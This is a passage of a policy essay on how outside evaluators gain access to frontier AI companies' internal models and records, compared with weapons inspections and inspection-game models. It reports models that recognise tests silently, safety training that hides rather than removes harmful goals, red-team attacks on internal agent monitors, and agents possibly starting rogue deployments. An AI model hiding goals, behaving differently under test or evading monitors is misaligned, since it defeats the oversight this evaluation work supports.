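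"Grey-box" access adds some information about the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This helps testers find rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time, a tester who can only read its answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities could find it in one.

"White-box" access lets evaluators examine the whole model, including its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further, to see what it could easily learn to do. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the goal. Someone who reads only the model's answers may not be able to tell whether the goal is still there. Models also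 sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo reports that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. But researchers are still learning to interpret activations, so finding nothing suspicious in them does not prove that a model is safe.

Evaluators need company records and what staff tell them to learn how a developer uses its model, because even complete access to the model does not show this. In its 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

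Evaluators with this kind of access can check a developer's reasoning as well as its model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

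Staff can explain things that documents leave out, although they may misjudge their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic employees told METR that autumn. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for training runs.

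Some evaluators have also tested the safeguards that companies use internally. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. In each, evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems that the company uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). They found new weaknesses at both companies, which they would have been very unlikely to find by questioning a public chatbot.

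Evaluators' findings are most reliable when they can compare one kind of evidence with another, because evaluators who have only records must trust the people who wrote them. The IAEA made such a comparison when it checked North Korea's declaration against samples from its reprocessing plant.

### Portfolio blindness

Suppose an evaluator tests a company's public model thoroughly and correctly finds it safe. The public may conclude that all of the company's AI is safe, even though the evaluator did not test a stronger model that only the company's staff use. This report calls this mistake portfolio blindness.

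Testing one model may reveal little about another. If an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a dangerous internal model, a perfect test of a different model leaves that estimate at 20%, unless the two models have something relevant in common. They often do, because developers reuse data and training methods. But a new ability may appear first in the stronger model, and testers of the weaker one would miss it.

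Scores for internal models can also change estimates of how fast a company is progressing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer held once METR also published scores for internal models. Adding the most recent of these scores raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

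An AI model can cause harm even if its developer never sells it, because staff may use it internally to write code or help train its successor. In its plans for late 2025 onwards, METR (2025) therefore proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into a report on the industry.

### The Frontier Risk Report and its terms

METR tried this approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to its summary, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

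METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, might try, and would be stopped by the companies' safeguards. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that making them very hard to shut down would become substantially easier in the following months.

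Tests of public models alone could not have supported this conclusion. It still depends on each company having given METR its most capable model.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regarded as a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for permission. But METR also made several concessions:

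- A company could leave the project without any public announcement, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

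METR disclosed all this itself and said the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

The companies' right to withdraw quietly matters most. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking what it could publish, so a company could apparently have read unwelcome findings and then withdrawn. In the earlier model, this amounts to removing the penalty for detection, so even a concealer that expected METR to find something could gain by taking part. The participation of these four companies is therefore weak evidence of good faith. But the right to withdraw may have helped persuade them to take part, and METR learned about internal models that no outsider might otherwise have examined.

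### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made the same promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It has also engaged other evaluators, including SecureBio, but gives them less access and narrower publication rights.

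OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separate projects, each with an agreed scope. The table compares these projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who learns the results | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | The public | Confidential details, through narrow redactions |
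| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors | The public, in two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI and the public | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI and the public | Confidential information |
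| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Confidential information |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In the principles that Constantin (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. Delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, as long as the delay has a limit.

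Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. OpenAI agreed to provide selected training checkpoints and records of how it intervened in training, an arrangement close to the assessment of training runs that Apollo had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project of six weeks on site.

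*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's terms that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule prevents a casual or mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's honest account out of the report. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

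OpenAI's programme offers deep access to selected subjects, whereas Anthropic promised METR broad access to the company. A limited scope can bring back portfolio blindness. For example, METR may set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but the first phase of its work would not cover a problem that arose only in a smaller run.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase and says it meets the commitments companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, since companies committed to less in the accord than Altman had promised. The criticism of the first phase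 is fair, but outsiders can judge the programme better once they see whether the next phase is broader.

### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

A review METR published on 20 October shows what outsiders can gain when an evaluator reads a company's private account. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals the company did not intend.

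The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. The reviewers read them in the internal version and concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

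Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. A company that wanted to look safer would also have withheld them. The reviewers could not determine the motive, but they could tell the public which way the missing evidence pointed, and this is much more useful than only noting that evidence is missing.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal report. Their agreement preceded the embedded arrangement and allowed Anthropic to redact their text or veto its publication, but Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions.

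A company's right to veto reviews can mislead readers even when the company has not used it on the review they are reading. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Of the eight reviews the public sees, 75% will be favourable, instead of 60%. A published critical review shows that Anthropic did not block it, but readers cannot know how many other reviews written on the same terms are missing.

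### The redactions of November 2026

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

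METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and could help its competitors develop AI faster.

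METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's main analysis of the public test scores put the increase in the rate of improvement at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could reasonably doubt that Anthropic had sped up much. METR also relied on the redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that much of it could plausibly be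 interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

The study also revealed the private estimate behind one of Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

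In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The argument has some force, because publishing methods for faster AI development could increase the risk that METR was studying. Publishing them would also help Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy as well as a safety argument for it.

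Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then examine it without giving it to rival companies, provided they kept it secret.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a broader objection before the study appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that it is too early to rely on evaluators to verify safety claims in private, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might undermine human control, and people can't develop good standards if the evidence stays hidden.

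AI evaluators often have to interpret uncertain evidence by methods that other experts might dispute, whereas nuclear inspectors can use accepted tests. When the IAEA dated North Korea's plutonium, it used a rate of radioactive decay that any physicist could look up. An inspector with an accepted test can reasonably report the result and keep some details secret. But experts cannot dispute an AI evaluator's analysis if they have not seen it, so redactions are a greater loss to the public in AI evaluation than in a field with settled methods.

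### Are the evaluators independent enough?

In September, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges was responding to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike METR's staff, bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers.

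Gyges objects first to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from evaluating these companies.

Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges says these may be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

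METR's About page addresses some of these concerns. METR relies on donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Chan and Huamani (2026) also reported in an Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR accepts no payment for its assessments. None of this removes the social ties, but readers can take disclosed ties into account.

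METR's record is a better answer. After Gyges wrote, METR called one Anthropic argument far from adequate and said that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would probably not have published either statement. But the record includes only what METR chose or was able to publish, so it doesn't show how often METR has withheld criticism, and METR had admitted to leaving unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report*.

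The objection about staffing is stronger. METR had about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, while Anthropic had thousands. A small staff can study a few questions well, as the November assessment showed, but cannot watch everything a large company does. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to grow, but more staff would help only if companies gave them enough to examine.

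Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR if it becomes troublesome. METR has admitted that its work depends on good relationships, which supports this concern. However, Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, and ending it after a critical report would attract attention. Hyde found that refusing election observers became suspicious once most governments invited them. Refusing embedded evaluators could also become suspicious if more companies adopt them, but by late 2026 very few had.

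Independence is also an issue at OpenAI. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the public should not give it the same weight as an independent audit.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions would exclude some obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses its evaluators and could choose sympathetic ones without breaking either condition.

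### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and some of its design. An evaluator who works at several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Someone could also steal an honest evaluator's access.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, organised a task force on these dangers with support from Google. It drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven categories of risk:

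1. Theft of the model.
2. Reconstruction of its abilities.
3. Manipulation of the model.
4. Ways around its safeguards.
5. Accidental exposure of information.
6. Stolen passwords or other credentials.
7. Access that continues after it should have ended.

The task force then rated how severe each risk would be for six types of access, from sending a model questions to examining its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. Developers can use these ratings to choose precautions for each evaluation, such as giving an evaluator only the access a task requires and ending it on a fixed date. Google's support matters because the company develops AI and has an interest in how outsiders see these risks. But Hurel and colleagues want secure access to make deeper evaluation possible, and warn that developers' fears currently leave evaluators without the information they need.

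Attackers target AI evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

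METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to reduce the risk of leaks. Only the researchers directly involved know about the most sensitive unreleased models, which they refer to by codenames. Evaluators can reduce the risk further by working on a developer's premises, because the material does not have to leave the building.

These measures resemble the managed access rules for chemical weapons inspections, which protect a host's secrets while still requiring it to answer inspectors' questions. Security concerns justify controlling who sees sensitive evidence and where. They are a weaker reason for withholding it from all outsiders, and they cannot justify hiding an embarrassing result that contains no secret.

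A developer may also be willing to show an evaluator more if it can redact the report. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for the November study than for the October review, and then removed much more from the published version. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have shown METR less. Redaction may therefore allow a better-informed judgment, but the public cannot fully check it.

### Voluntary access and legal duties

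Treaties or Security Council resolutions legally required Iraq, North Korea and Syria to admit inspectors. When one of them refused, other states could call the refusal a breach and try to punish it.

Much of the access described here is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. Chan and Huamani report that US President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The White House accord includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge gives evaluators no right of entry if a company changes its mind.

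European rules go further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information, and time. But the code does not say exactly what counts as appropriate, so developers and evaluators still have much to negotiate.

A developer's refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than North Korea's was, because it may not break any promise and the developer may only be protecting a trade secret or saving staff time. Accepting an assessment is not strong evidence of honesty either, if the developer can choose the evaluator, limit the scope and end the arrangement at any time.

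North Korea kept inspectors out of its suspected waste sites despite its legal duties, but because of those duties, the refusal went on record and came before the Security Council. When an AI developer turns down an evaluator's request, the public may never hear about it unless the evaluator has the right to tell them.

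## Inspection rules that raise the cost of deception

An AI developer loses little by refusing an evaluator's request if it can do so in private, but better rules could change that. In the earlier model, a rule makes concealment less attractive if it raises the probability of detection, the cost of hiding or the penalty for being caught. Weapons inspectors have tried several such rules on governments that were lying to them, and the results are a rough guide to what might work for AI.

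### Letting inspectors choose where to look

Suppose a country has 100 sites and hides something at three of them. Inspectors pick 20 sites at random. They miss everything only if all three hiding places are among the 80 sites they don't visit, and the chance of that is:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) ≈ 0.51

They therefore have a 49% chance of visiting at least one hiding place. If the host picks the 20 sites instead, the chance can be zero.

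Random visits are not very efficient for finding something rare. Inspectors would need 63 visits to raise the chance of success to 95%. If they recognised the hidden item at only half the hiding places they visited, 20 visits would succeed 27% of the time. But a random sample is informative even when inspectors find nothing. If 13 of the 100 sites were hiding something, 20 random visits would reach at least one of them about 96% of the time, so a clean result makes cheating on that scale unlikely. Inspectors could not conclude this if the host had picked the 20 sites.

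Before 1990, the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq visited only declared sites, but UNSCOM chose its own targets. Tucker reports that by 1996 a unit at UNSCOM's New York headquarters was identifying most of the suspect sites for surprise visits. Iraqi officials tended to be cordial at declared sites, but could quickly turn hostile when a team arrived at an undeclared site they wanted to hide.

Syria offers a closer comparison because the OPCW worked there both with and without the freedom to choose sites. It found the undeclared bombs and rockets only after a new government let it visit the places on the inspectors' own list. That government also handed over documents, so the choice of sites was not the only change.

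An AI evaluator could similarly draw at random from a developer's full list of checkpoints, training records or employees, instead of examining the ones the developer offers. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors similar freedom to define their own tests, rather than just validate methods the company has chosen, and to adjust their scope as problems emerge. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

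Inspectors who can choose freely from an incomplete list still can't choose what it leaves out. A random draw may also expose secrets that have nothing to do with safety, which gives honest developers a reason to resist it.

### Arriving without warning

A host that knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. According to Tucker, UNSCOM's teams took roundabout routes so that their Iraqi escorts would not learn the destination until the last moment. The teams usually told workers at the site not to leave, while helicopter crews watched for anyone removing equipment.

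Surprise inspections also deter cheating without requiring inspectors to visit all the time. Game theorists study this with inspection games, which Dresher and Kuhn introduced in the early 1960s. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the motivation was to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In a simple version, a host decides whether to cheat while inspectors decide whether to visit, and neither knows what the other has chosen. A host that complies gets 0. One that cheats gains 10 if it escapes detection and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. (These are the payoffs from the earlier model, without the cost of hiding.) If inspectors visit a share f of the time and always detect cheating when they do, the average payoff from cheating is:

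10(1 − f) − 30f = 10 − 40f

The payoff from cheating falls to zero when inspectors visit a quarter of the time (f = 1/4). If a visit detects cheating only half the time, the payoff becomes 10 − 20f, and inspectors must visit half the time to remove the gain. If a visit detects cheating less than a quarter of the time, even constant visits will not remove the gain.

Suppose that each visit costs the inspectors 2 and each undetected violation costs them 20. If the host never cheated, the inspectors would save money by staying home, but then the host would cheat. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its odds. With perfect detection, the inspectors visit a quarter of the time and the host cheats a tenth of the time. At that rate of cheating, skipping a visit costs the inspectors 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, the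 same as making one. If a visit detects cheating only half the time, the host cheats a fifth of the time.

A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the penalty rises from 30 to 70, inspectors can remove the gain from cheating by visiting only an eighth of the time, so they visit less and the host still cheats a tenth of the time. Inspectors can avoid this by committing in advance to a rate slightly above the break-even point and keeping to it even when they find nothing. The host then does best by never cheating. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits this approach, called inspector leadership, to work by Maschler in the 1960s.

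Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits, so a host that keeps count can cheat safely once they are used up. Suppose inspectors have one visit to use over four years, with the original payoffs and perfect detection. The host's average gain is then about 4.3, by von Stengel's formula. If inspectors instead had a one-in-four chance of visiting each year, they would still average one visit every four years, but the host would gain nothing by cheating.

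Real inspectors also raise false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) treats these and missed violations as the two natural kinds of error. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest host on a tenth of visits, and the host suffered the full penalty of 30, they would need to visit 27% of the time instead of 25%. The increase is small, but the false alarms would also give honest hosts a new reason to keep inspectors out.

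A test just before an AI model's release is much like a single inspection on a date the host knows in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and letting findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Evaluators could also ask on random dates to see current records or the model that staff are using that day. Embedded evaluators need surprise visits less, as long as they can examine something new without first asking permission.

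Unannounced inspections work better for checking records than for long experiments, which usually need the developer's help to set up. Some models can also recognise tests from their content, even when the company had no notice.

### Using information the host does not control

A good tip can help inspectors more than many extra visits. If they learn that the three hiding places are among 30 particular sites, 20 random visits to those sites will reach at least one hiding place 97% of the time, up from 49% without the tip. But if there is an even chance that the tip is completely wrong, the figure falls back to about 49%, and inspectors would do just as well without it. Keeping some visits for places nobody has mentioned is therefore sensible.

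UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some of them pointed out suspect facilities that Iraq had omitted. In June 1991, a human source helped identify the calutrons, large saucer-shaped objects that had puzzled American intelligence analysts. But governments were wary of sharing secrets, and UNSCOM's staff could not keep American satellite photographs to study. That September, the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM told the Americans what it wanted photographed and kept the film.

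Satellite images revealed the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, and suppliers' records revealed Iraq's unexplained purchases of growth medium. In both cases, the host country could alter its own sites and papers but could not control evidence held elsewhere.

Tucker writes that Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and adjusted their declarations to match, until the declarations resembled Western intelligence assessments. Inspectors can make this harder by asking for a full declaration before they reveal their evidence.

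People who leave a secret programme are a less reliable source than photographs. Hussein Kamel's defection produced real evidence, but The Conversation notes that the inspections in Iraq also showed the limits of information from defectors and intelligence agencies. People who leave may exaggerate or sincerely repeat something false, so their accounts are most useful when inspectors can check them.

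### Protecting employees who report problems

Inspectors' best source of information about an AI company may be its employees. Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden problem has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If five know, it is 10%. Protecting employees who report can raise the 2%. It can also make hiding a problem harder, because whoever is hiding it must keep the secret within a smaller group, which will probably get less done.

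The assumption of independence matters because a large group whose members all fear the same punishment may keep a secret almost as well as a small one. Iraq denied its biological weapons programme for years, even though many people had worked on it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report safety problems. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

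These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team might notice a problem first. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision may be legal. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may safely report to.

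New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, without mentioning whistleblowers. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups was still pressing for federal whistleblower protection. Its letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), cited several whistleblower accounts from that summer and listed such protection among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

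In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them believed the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. This is one side's account and does not establish why OpenAI fired them. But employees elsewhere may believe it, and fear of dismissal can discourage reports whether or not it is justified.

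### Giving inspectors a wider legal right of access

After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA wanted better ways to find undeclared nuclear work. Carlson explains that ordinary safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty already gave the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, including undeclared material. But inspectors had little information about undeclared work, and a special inspection was a confrontational way to get more.

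The IAEA's board approved a standard text for the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can check these places at short notice, sometimes within two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples from surfaces, soil and water.

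These provisions address failures in Iraq and North Korea. Iraq had done secret work at a research centre that IAEA inspectors regularly visited, and a list of every building there would have given them more to check. In North Korea, one suspected waste store stood close to the reprocessing plant, so under these provisions inspectors might have been able to visit it routinely, without first accusing the government of anything.

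More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but adopting it is voluntary. North Korea never adopted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Brazil has also long declined to sign, so refusal does not prove that a state is hiding something. Because the states that worry inspectors most can stay out, it is hard to measure how much cheating the protocol has prevented.

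The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing challenge inspections, which a host cannot refuse, but no state had requested one by 2025, even for Syria. The threat of one may have deterred some cheats. In the inspection game, though, the right to inspect does not deter a host that expects no visits.

Governments have reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and it may reveal intelligence sources. If a government is 60% sure that a site contains weapons, and inspectors would find them half the time if they were there, it has only a 30% chance of proving its case. If a state abuses its right to request inspections, the OPCW's Executive Council can consider whether it should pay some of the costs. The Additional Protocol avoids much of this difficulty because the inspectors decide when to visit, and a visit does not imply that anyone suspects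 the host.

Carlson distinguishes comprehensive safeguards from the agreements that India, Israel and Pakistan have, which cover only named plants or materials. Most AI evaluations are closer to the latter, since the contract lists what the evaluator may examine. An AI version of the Additional Protocol would require a developer to declare all of its advanced models and major training runs, and would let evaluators check any of them without first showing that something was wrong. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act provides some of this access by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either because the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate serious risks.

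### Making sure that someone acts on a finding

Detection deters little if nothing happens afterwards. Suppose that other states disagree so often that a state caught cheating suffers the penalty of 30 only one time in three, and otherwise just loses its gain. The average penalty is then 10, and inspectors with perfect detection must visit half the time instead of a quarter of the time to deter cheating. If nobody responds, cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors visit constantly.

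In Iraq, the inspectors' own powers were often not enough to make the government cooperate. The Conversation reports that Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, chose carefully when to seek the Security Council's support, so that he could threaten renewed military action without exhausting the council's patience. Iraq often gave way, and the United States and its allies carried out fewer air strikes than they threatened. From 1997 the council was more openly divided. France and Russia wanted to end inspections and sanctions sooner, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure.

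The Security Council imposed no penalty on North Korea in 1993, and Syria's false declaration went unpunished for years. But harsher punishment might not have worked, since Iraq had less reason to comply once its leaders expected sanctions to continue regardless. A penalty deters cheating best if it reliably follows a violation and ends when the violation does.

When outside testers find a serious problem in an AI model, the developer usually decides what to do about it. By late 2026, several members of the US Congress wanted to give the government that power. In September, Senator Adam Schiff called for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His reasoning was similar to that of the coalition, which argued in its letter that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

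Some earlier proposals were narrower. In July, Representative Ted Lieu sponsored a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act, from the same week, would have required independent audits and incident reports under uniform national rules.

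Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms of Anthropic's own draft, which it circulated. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

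Critics thought this threshold was too high. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and ranks the SAFE AI Act strongest. The table also includes Anthropic's draft.

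| Proposal | Who would examine models | How the government could stop a model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Introduced by Schiff on 3 December |
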